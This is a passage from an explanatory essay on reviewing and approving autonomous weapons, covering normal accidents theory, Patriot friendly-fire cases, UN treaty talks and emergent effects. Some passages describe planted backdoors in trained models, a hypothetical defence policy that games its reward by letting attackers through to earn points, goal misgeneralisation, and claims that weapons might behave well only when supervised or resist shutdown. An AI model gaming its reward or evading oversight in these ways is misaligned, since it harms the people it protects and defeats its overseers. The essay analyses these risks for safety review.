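Combat quickly exposes failures that hurt the side using the weapon. Ukrainians could compare launches with interceptions every week, so the trouble with jet drones showed up within a month or two. If the hypothetical launcher drone lost its way under jamming, its operators would soon notice that enemy launchers kept firing. They might take longer to find the cause, since a drone that never reaches its target could have been jammed, shot down or fooled.

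The bus under the patterned tarpaulin is a harder case. The attack destroys the drone and its camera, so unless someone examines the site, the army may record a destroyed launcher. The failure would then appear in the combat data as a success, and retraining the model on those records would make it worse.

An enemy can also choose when a weakness becomes visible. A backdoor is a fault planted in a trained model that has no effect until a chosen trigger appears. An enemy with one may save it for a major battle, after the army has bought thousands of drones because of their clean record. Enlarging the fleet can also reveal emergent effects that a small trial missed. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might exchange scores, while a thousand form 499,500.

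Competition can also reward the wrong design. Lowering the launcher drone's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would make it hit more launchers and probably more lorries and buses. If judges count only launchers, the version with the lower threshold wins. The measures the Pentagon has publicised mostly concern speed and cost. Its 2025 overhaul introduced scorecards on how long weapons take to reach troops, and the new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange". West and Strasiser could add mistaken strikes to the evidence used to decide which systems to scale, which would make the case for learning in use much stronger.

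Faster approval often puts the risk of mistakes on people who don't benefit from the speed. Soldiers gain protection, although they also risk friendly fire. Civilians near a target bear much of the risk from a strike drone and have no say in how early the army uses it. Counter-drone weapons mostly target machines, so the risk to bystanders is usually smaller, but debris and stray shots can still hurt people, and jamming can disrupt other equipment. Ross acknowledged part of this problem in the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*, saying that some battlefield methods do not suit the United States itself, so his task force concentrates on stopping drones with little collateral damage. People who live near a foreign battlefield may not get the same care.

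### The reply from advocates of speed

Advocates can answer that civilians also suffer when better technology arrives late. Weeks before the new targeting doctrine, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help fix targeting problems, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to check. Bloomberg did not report that AI caused the strike or that such a check would have prevented it. A map check is a decision aid, so this example supports faster adoption of that kind of software more than faster adoption of weapons that choose their own targets.

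A stronger argument for faster approval is that armies need to repair faulty models quickly. If an army learns that a printed tarpaulin fools its drone, and approving a corrected model takes six months, commanders must either keep using a weapon with a known fault or do without it. Supporters of rigorous review should accept this point, since Directive 3000.09 already requires that engineers be able to correct unintended behaviour quickly. The corrected model still needs testing, because retraining it to ignore one pattern may cause new mistakes elsewhere.

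Advocates also argue that approval can be fast and still careful. West and Strasiser told industry that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. An interim approval can limit the risk by allowing, for example, twenty interceptors at one remote base for sixty days. Troops get some protection, and officials can withdraw the approval if something goes wrong.

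This works best when officials can see that something has gone wrong. They could make interim approval conditional on an independent check of every engagement, and grant permanent approval only after someone has examined the results. Neither the Pentagon's release nor ExecutiveGov's account of the memorandum mentions such a condition, but the power to issue conditional approvals would allow it.

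## The case that some systems cannot be approved safely

Some critics think that the worst faults in some weapons will stay hidden until they kill people, however long the review takes. Advocates of rigorous review and advocates of speed both assume instead that testers will find a weapon's dangerous faults before fielding or troops will find them afterwards. The critics argue that an official who approves a weapon needs some idea of how often it will fail and how much damage it will do, and that nobody can tell either in advance for weapons of this kind. This argument doesn't depend on showing that such weapons fail often.

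### Normal accidents

This argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory, published in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that some systems will eventually have accidents because of their structure, even if everyone who runs them is careful. These systems have complex interactions, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack between parts that trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Either property alone is easier to manage. A dam is tightly coupled and gives people little time to act once the wall starts to fail, but engineers can trace how walls fail. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but staff usually have time to fix a problem such as a mix-up over exam dates.

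The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts. A seal leaked in the cooling system, and moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that the reactor needed. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed in their line, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. Operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Each fault was simple and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

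The hypothetical pair of launcher-hunting drones has both properties on a small scale. Each drone's score depends on the other's through a loop that no operator can see, and the four messages that raise the score from 0.60 to 0.96 could pass in well under a second. An engineer could loosen the coupling by making the drones wait for an operator before acting on a shared score, although a real launcher might drive away in the meantime. Perrow accepted this kind of remedy. For the most dangerous systems, he thought people had to live with the risk, shut the system down or redesign it radically.

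UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) applied the theory to autonomous weapons. The institute expected at least some of them to be complex and tightly coupled, or to be part of larger systems that are. It warned about hidden feedback loops, which operators can only infer and may never suspect if their mental picture of the machine doesn't include them. Reviewers have the same problem because they base their test plans on their own picture of the weapon.

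Scharre accepts that such accidents may be rare, but points out that they add up over many encounters. Officials might reasonably think a weapon safe if it has a one-in-10,000 chance of firing on friendly forces at each encounter, but over two million encounters it would fire on them about 200 times. He uses the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 to show that encounters can number in the millions.

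Officials could still make a sensible decision if they knew the one-in-10,000 figure. But people often cannot estimate such a rate for a complex system, which is a more serious problem. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

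Submarines are a difficult case for Perrow's theory. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 of them outside combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a safety programme covering design, materials, construction and testing, and by 2003 it had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many other forces could match this record. Still, it shows that "unavoidable" accidents can become very rare when a disciplined organisation controls how people build and run the system. However, SUBSAFE's figures cover only losses outside combat, when no enemy was trying to cause an accident.

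### When an enemy is part of the system

Scharre argues that military systems differ from nuclear plants because they exist to face an opponent, whereas everyone at a plant wants it to run safely. An army cannot get the enemy's real software to test its drones against. If the launcher-hunting drones meet enemy drones that react to them, the two sides form a larger system that no reviewer has observed.

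Scharre draws a civilian parallel with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Trading programs from rival firms reacted to one another and made the fall worse. US authorities later charged a trader with manipulating the market, so someone may also have exploited the programs' predictable behaviour. Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading. No regulator can stop both sides in a war, and Scharre worries about a "flash war" that escalates before people can intervene.

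Arthur Holland Michel made a similar argument about data in *Known Unknowns* (UNIDIR, 2021). He distinguished four kinds of data problem. For the launcher drone, incomplete data might be an image of a lorry half hidden by trees, low-quality data might be an image blurred by dust, and false data might be a position computed from fake satellite signals. Discrepant data, such as an image of a lorry in snow, are accurate but differ from the data engineers used to build and test the system. He argued that because battlefields vary more than any collection of test data, some failures are certain to occur but impossible to anticipate.

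Testers can estimate how often dust and snow will cause failures without knowing when each failure will happen, much as a fire insurer can set a price without knowing which houses will burn this year. They can't do this for false data, because an enemy chooses when and where to send it. Holland Michel's argument against approval is therefore much stronger for deliberate attacks than for ordinary variation in battlefield conditions.

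### How far one failure can spread

Scharre measures a weapon's "damage potential" by the harm it could do between the start of a failure and its correction by a person. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. An operator launches the American HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook civilian objects for radars, the Harpy would have far more time and space to find one. A reusable drone carrying several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

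A reviewer can use this measure without knowing what will cause the failure, and it supports the limits that advocates of rigorous review already favour, such as a single warhead and a short flight. But limits on each drone do not cap the total damage a fleet can do. If a thousand drones carry the same model, one flaw could produce a thousand mistaken attacks, each within that drone's permitted area. Scharre thinks this is a key difference from human soldiers, because thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake.

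A person who approves each attack could stop the flaw from spreading, but UNIDIR doubted that teams of people and machines alone would be enough to prevent accidents. It cited aerospace research in which more autonomy sometimes increased users' workload and left them struggling to understand what the machine was doing.

In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022), Daniele Amoroso, Denise Garcia and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that adversarial attacks change what human control must involve. A small change to an image can make a trained model commit an error that no person looking at the same scene would make, so a person can catch the error if she can examine the scene for herself. Suppose a patterned tarpaulin on a bus makes the model classify it as a launcher. If the operator sees only a box labelled "launcher, 0.97", her approval adds almost no protection. If she has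 ten seconds of clear video, she will probably notice that the vehicle is a bus. A reviewer who accepts this argument would have to check what the operator sees and how long she has to look, as well as whether the system requires her approval.

### From the argument to a rule

Scharre thinks the military necessity of autonomous weapons must be "quite high" to justify the risk, but he does not conclude that states should ban them. He wants a person to authorise targets whenever communications allow. His model is the C-RAM, a gun system that protects US bases from rockets and mortar shells. Software tracks the incoming rounds and blocks fire around friendly aircraft, while a person confirms each target. The pause for confirmation keeps one mistake from leading straight to another. When missiles would otherwise overwhelm the crew, he accepts faster weapons that a person only supervises. He is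 more doubtful about weapons that keep searching for new targets after losing contact with their operators, and he wants states to agree on common rules.

Some policy specialists want a stricter rule that requires "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. That would rule out the launcher drone as designed, whatever its test results. A drone that complied would be useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio, unless an operator had already chosen the particular launcher to attack.

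A third approach limits where, when and against what a weapon may act. Scharre thought autonomous weapons could probably operate lawfully against military vehicles where no civilians were present, if forces restricted them tightly in time and space. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that includes limits on targets, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. One of its reasons is that a bus carrying soldiers may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The restriction would help with that problem, but it would not stop a printed pattern from making an ordinary bus look like a launcher.

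The Red Cross also wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that are unpredictable. For unpredictable weapons, it backed a draft ban on using those whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This wording is narrower than "unpredictable" suggests because it concerns only effects. A drone whose model nobody can explain might still pass if its operators could keep its worst effects within lawful limits. Forces could not lawfully use a drone that might strike anything in a city, even if it had an excellent average score in trials.

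Campaigners for a wider treaty are concerned about more than the risk of accidents. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also cites legal, ethical and accountability concerns. Perrow's theory supports only part of this programme, because someone who objects to a machine choosing to kill a person would object even if the machine never made a mistake.

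### The UN talks

States have discussed these proposals for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, its expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

The July 2026 draft moved substantially towards the critics' position. As the ICRC described it, the draft contained the ban based on effects, required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and provided for testing in "realistic and variable" surroundings. In January, however, some participants had complained that the text then under discussion omitted earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

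The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch said Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened the report, and that the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report also dropped its references to design and development, which is when test teams can most easily get a weapon changed. Human Rights Watch did not list testing among the deletions. The report kept restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and affirmed the need for human control and judgment.

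The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, telling delegates preparing for the conference what remained. He said the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring predictability, because an officer can understand what a drone should do over a farm without knowing how often it will do something else.

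The experts' draft of December 2025 covered legal reviews and repeating them after a weapon is modified, but it predates the last-minute changes. The September text is in any case not binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Another UN transcript records Türkiye's view that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

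In November the review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal treaty negotiations but could not get consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reported that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said states would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture.

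Support is broader outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement that A News quoted. Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to consider a separate process that does not need every state's consent, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Such a process could produce a treaty sooner, but probably without some of the countries that make the weapons.

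### The comparison with human error

People also make mistakes and commit atrocities in war, and older weapons also fail unpredictably. Defenders of autonomous weapons therefore argue that reviewers should compare error rates and approve a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers or weapons it would replace. Russia made a related argument in September, telling other states that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

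The certainty that a weapon will eventually fail is not reason enough alone to reject it. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, and some will crash, but people fly in them because crashes are rare. Critics also have to consider what happens if officials refuse approval. If the army uses artillery instead of the launcher drone, more civilians may die, although nobody would classify those deaths as normal accidents.

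But an average rate leaves out how the errors are distributed. Suppose a thousand crews make one attack each per day, and 1 per cent of the attacks hit the wrong target. If the crews' errors are independent, the army can expect about ten mistakes a day, and hardly ever more than 25. Suppose software then halves the rate, to an average of five a day, but all its errors come from one shared flaw. There might be no mistakes for 199 days and a thousand on the 200th. The software still harms fewer people over the period, but a thousand mistaken attacks in one day could start a new war. People's errors are not entirely independent either, since a whole force can act on one wrong map, so the difference is one of degree.

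An enemy makes it even harder to compare software with people. The software's rate of 0.5 per cent was measured under particular conditions, and an opponent who finds the flaw can trigger the failure on any day, rather than wait for the one day in 200 when it would otherwise occur. A fair comparison would test people and software against the same deception and count the worst day as well as the average. People might do badly in that test too, since decoys have long fooled soldiers.

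Whether the launcher drone can be approved depends on how the army uses it. One drone over a square that civilians have left could reasonably pass review, because even its worst failure would do limited harm. A thousand copies over inhabited areas, with no one checking their targets, are much harder to approve. Reviewers would need evidence that one flaw could not cause errors across most of the fleet before someone stopped it. A low error rate in trials would not provide that evidence.

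## How emergent effects arise

Reviewers are more likely to find an emergent effect if they know how such effects arise. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) gives the example of a satellite phone call on which two people keep speaking at once and then pausing together. Both have normal speaking habits, but the signal arrives late, so each hears a pause, starts to talk, and then hears the other person, who started at the same moment. Studying only one speaker would not reveal the problem.

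Emergent effects can arise in weapons when parts that work well individually combine badly, when automated systems react to each other, or when drones following simple rules form a swarm pattern nobody planned. Training can also produce software that scores well by behaving in ways its designers didn't want, and crews can change their habits to suit a machine. Several of these causes contributed when US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

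### The loss of the Tornado

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it had no general task of shooting down aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss of the second jet. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. Their equipment sent the jet an identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor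 hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen.

The software classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to the identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards the base met them. In the inquiry's view, the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

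A working transponder would have prevented the attack. In the identification friend or foe system, a ground station sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The battery was using an encrypted version called Mode 4. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have replied in either mode.

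The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of friendly flights, which would probably have helped them recognise the jet. The missing equipment may also have made it harder for them to get the Mode 1 codes.

Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats rather than false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Tornado's crew followed the published route home, which planners had drawn up without accounting for the Patriot batteries. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed.

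Someone reviewing these safeguards separately could easily have overestimated the protection they gave together. Suppose the transponder, the Mode 1 codes and the wider air picture each failed on one flight in a hundred. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together on one flight in a million. But if one missing set of radios removed both the codes and the air picture, all three would fail together on one flight in 10,000.

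US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed the transponder failure as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the Army had programmed, equipped or used Patriot. The RAF list is more useful to a reviewer because some transponders will always fail, and the other factors determined what happened when this one did.

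### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired again. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how this precaution contributed to the next accident. He writes that the batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires at a qualifying threat unless an operator stops it, but crews put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

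Both settings were reasonable. Automatic mode existed because a ballistic missile leaves little time for human decisions, and standby prevented hasty shots. But together they meant that an order to make a launcher ready amounted to an order to fire it if the battery was in automatic mode and a threat was on the screen.

According to Hawley, radar interference on 2 April produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, and either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot that this meant they would fire. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

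The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different account from Central Command. In this version, one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command post then ordered two interceptors launched.

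The accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. In Hawley's account, a person gave an order without understanding its effect. In Central Command's, several people made the same wrong judgment and acted on it. Central Command did not explain how a plane could be mistaken for a much faster missile, which the false track in Hawley's account would explain. But the Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and the public evidence does not show which account is correct.

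In Central Command's account, operators treated each new report as further confirmation, much as the hypothetical launcher-hunting drones did when they exchanged scores. A second battery adds evidence only if it can be right when the first is wrong. If both apply the same classification rules to the same kind of radar data, they may well make the same error.

The Air Force responded to the second accident by taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that needed intercepting. The Army later added satellite radio links to battalion command posts and improved the classification software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation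 Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

A similar accident happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025). No one died. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some of them systemic.

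### Two systems that react to each other

In a third incident in the 2003 war, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, destroying the radar but hurting nobody. The battery's defensive step had looked like an attack to the pilot. That exchange ended after one shot, but automated systems can keep reacting to each other for much longer.

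A pricing error on Amazon shows how emergent effects arise. In 2011, two sellers of the same biology book used software to set their prices. The first seller's program set its price at about 0.998 times the second's, which kept it slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The second seller may have had no copy in stock and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in.

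If the second seller starts at $100, the first program charges $99.80, and the second responds with 1.27 × $99.80, or $126.75. The first then moves to $126.49 and the second to about $160.65. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.27. The second seller's price reaches about $1,070 after ten rounds, $1.3 million after forty and $22.5 million after fifty-two. The real listing passed $23 million.

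A reviewer who tested either program alone would have passed it. Against a rival whose price stayed at $100, the first program would charge $99.80 and stop, and the second would charge $127 and stop. Both results make business sense. But when two such programs react to each other, prices keep rising if the product of their multipliers is above one and keep falling if it is below one. Paired with a rival that multiplied by 1.001, the first program would have slowly pushed its own price down. A reviewer could not have told from its code which would happen, because the other multiplier was in a competitor's software.

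Suppose two hostile countries patrol a border with drones. Country A's software keeps 0.9 times as many drones in the air as it counts on the other side, so that A never appears to be the aggressor. Country B's software keeps 1.5 times as many as it counts, for safety. Each round multiplies the numbers by 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35. If B starts with 10 drones, A sends up 9 and B raises its fleet to 13 or 14. If each round takes thirty seconds, B's rule requires about 200 drones after ten rounds, or five minutes.

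Country A's reviewers could test their software against 10, 50 and then 100 enemy drones, and it would always launch fewer than the enemy. They would see the problem only if the mock enemy reacted to A's launches. Even then, they would have to guess what multiplier the real enemy uses, because Country B keeps it secret and can change it overnight.

Automated opponents will not always escalate, because real forces run out of drones and, under many rules, the responses would die away instead of growing. Designers can also weaken the loop. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend tracing a fault through a system to see which later steps amplify it and which dampen it. Software can dampen a fault by ignoring small changes in its input. If A's software ignored changes of less than 20 per cent,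 a brief miscount would not set off a response, but B's increases of 35 per cent still would.

A fixed limit works better when the other side's rule is unknown. The booksellers could have required a person's approval to list any book above $500, and Country A could require an officer's approval to fly more than 20 drones. An enemy who learns of this limit can gain an advantage by sending 40 drones, but the limit doesn't require reviewers to predict the enemy's software.

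### Swarm rules and group patterns

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves, without a central controller giving each one orders. Each drone follows rules based on what it senses and what other drones report. The group's behaviour, which engineers may not have planned, depends on how many drones apply those rules at once.

Suppose twenty armed drones approach two rocket launchers, one to the east and one to the west. Engineers want the swarm to divide evenly, so every drone follows a simple rule. Once a second, it checks how many drones are heading for each launcher and joins the smaller group. At first twelve are heading east and eight west. All twelve eastern drones detect that the western group is smaller and switch. Now all twenty are heading west, so a second later they all turn east.

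The swarm swings from side to side until the batteries run down. If a village lies between the launchers, armed drones may pass over it repeatedly and crash there. The fault appears only when many drones switch to the smaller group at the same moment. A test with one real drone and nineteen simulated ones on fixed courses would miss it, because a single drone that joins the smaller group does make the split more even.

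Engineers could fix this by making the switching random. If each drone in the larger group switched with a probability of one in six, on average two of the twelve eastern drones would move, which is the number needed. About three times in four, the groups would end up equal or differ by two. Nobody could predict which drones would switch, but the swarm would do its job much better.

In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo argues more generally that a swarm can become less predictable in its individual members and more reliable as a whole, so rules that demand "predictability" need to specify the level at which it applies. He adds that unpredictable drones are harder for an enemy to defend against. He offers no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, and ordinary redundancy supports it. If each of five drones has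 a 70 per cent chance of reaching a launcher, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one reaches it is 99.8 per cent.

Whether that makes the swarm safer depends on the kind of failure. The mission may succeed even if only one drone hits the launcher, but a single mistaken drone could also kill a family in a nearby bus. If each of twenty drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong vehicle, the chance that at least one will do so is 18 per cent. The swarm can therefore be more reliable than a single drone at destroying its target and also more likely to cause an unintended engagement. Reviewers who accept Trusilo's argument about the mission still need a separate figure for mistakes by individual drones.

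### Training that rewards the wrong thing

The launcher-hunting drone's decision step was hand-written, so a reviewer could read its rules. Engineers can instead train a policy, a function that turns what a machine senses into actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy first acts more or less at random in a simulator. The training software scores the results with a formula called the reward and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the policy may score very well, but training optimises it for the reward, which may differ from what the engineers wanted.

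A hypothetical system defends a base against drones. It earns one point for each drone it destroys and loses five for each drone that hits the base. In the simulator, an enemy scout always arrives first. If the system destroys the scout, the other drones never come, and it earns one point. If it lets the scout go, ten drones attack. It has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one, so on average it gains 9.8 points and loses 1 point for drones that hit the base, a net gain of 8.8.

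Training will therefore favour letting the scout escape. The engineers wanted a safe base, but they get a policy that invites attacks because defeating them earns points. The launcher, radar and training software all work correctly. A tester who looked only at the 98 per cent interception rate might recommend approval.

Changing the reward may create a different problem. If the system loses points for hits on what it defends and gains none for interceptions, the highest-scoring policy in a simulator without friendly aircraft may be to shoot at everything that flies. To prevent this, engineers would have to add friendly aircraft to the simulator, some with broken transponders, and a large penalty for shooting them.

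Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of a system that is rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire in a conflict zone and begins attacking building sites and fireworks. The paper distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new conditions. The base-defence system could fail in this way if every hostile drone in the simulator came from the north and every friendly one from the south. A policy that shot at anything coming from the north would get a perfect score in the simulator, but once deployed it would also shoot at friendly aircraft returning from that direction.

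In a paper published by the campaign group Encode Justice, Colijn and Podar warn that weapons may behave well only under supervision or resist being switched off. They support these warnings with invented scenarios, such as the "rogue drone" story that the US Air Force denied, rather than cases involving real weapons. A simpler risk, which requires neither behavior, is that training can find an unwanted solution wherever the reward differs from the engineers' aim. More training tends to exploit that difference more fully.

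### Crews that adapt to the machine

People change their behaviour when they work with a machine, which can leave a weapon less safe even if its software stays the same. A crew sees correct recommendations for months and checks them less carefully. Commanders then see little reason to teach skills that the machine appears to have replaced. When the machine makes a mistake, the crew may have neither the habit of checking nor the skill to catch it.

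After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode, used less experienced crews and trained them less, according to Hawley. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

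After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked Army researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) placed much of the responsibility on people other than the crews. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what that involved or whether anyone could do it. Instructors drilled routines, and personnel managers often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. The official Army inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not operate such a deadly weapon.

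The conditions in Iraq made trusting the software especially dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile and identified all nine real missiles, about four of its 13 alarms would be false. Crews who had trained mostly on real attacks would have no reason to expect so many false alarms. Two of the eleven US Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft.

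Repeated poor advice can lead people to distrust a system or rely on it too much. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical air traffic control system whose suggestions are too hard to understand in the time available. Controllers may learn to ignore the suggestions, even when they are right, or accept them without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues did not test this on real controllers, but the example illustrates why the safety effect of having a person approve each attack can vary. The same operator may check carefully in the first week and press "approve" automatically by the tenth.

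The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control and changing the software, displays and training. Hawley has since come to doubt that better training is enough, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then intervening at the right moment. He says that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

### When "emergent" explains a failure

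People sometimes call a failure "emergent" when they mean that nobody expected it. Tate and Sparrow define emergent behaviour as behaviour that is hard to predict from a system's individual elements, and the definition Trusilo quotes is similar. But that difficulty depends partly on how much effort went into predicting the behaviour, so a team that did little testing could call almost any failure emergent.

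Calling a failure emergent explains more when investigators can name the interaction behind it and show that the failure disappears when they break that interaction. The Amazon loop meets this standard because fixing either seller's price makes the other seller's program settle immediately. The swinging swarm also meets it because the oscillation stops if nineteen drones hold their course.

Some of the Patriot's problems were known faults in individual parts, and calling them emergent would excuse the people who had the test results and did not act on them. Hawley wrote in 2007 that operational tests before the war had already shown that the software misclassified objects, but that engineers did not fully correct this and the warnings did not reach crew training. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.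 Scharre adds that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

The way the faults combined is a better candidate for an emergent effect. The accident happened because a jet was descending, its transponder was silent, the classification rules were broad and the battery lacked its radios. A working transponder alone would have prevented it. Normal accident theory helps to explain why people overlook such interactions. But exercises had already revealed two of the weaknesses, so reviewers had good reason to ask what would happen if both occurred at the same time.

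Modern trained models make it harder to tell whether a failure comes from an interaction between parts or a fault in one part. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a system that sometimes fails to warn soldiers of a threat. The sensor may have missed the threat, the model may have misidentified it, a later step may have judged it unimportant, or several of these may have happened together. If engineers cannot inspect the model's internal workings, they may be unable to tell which. Calling the failure "emergent" is then a guess about its cause, and a reviewer should ask for better records from inside the system before accepting that explanation.

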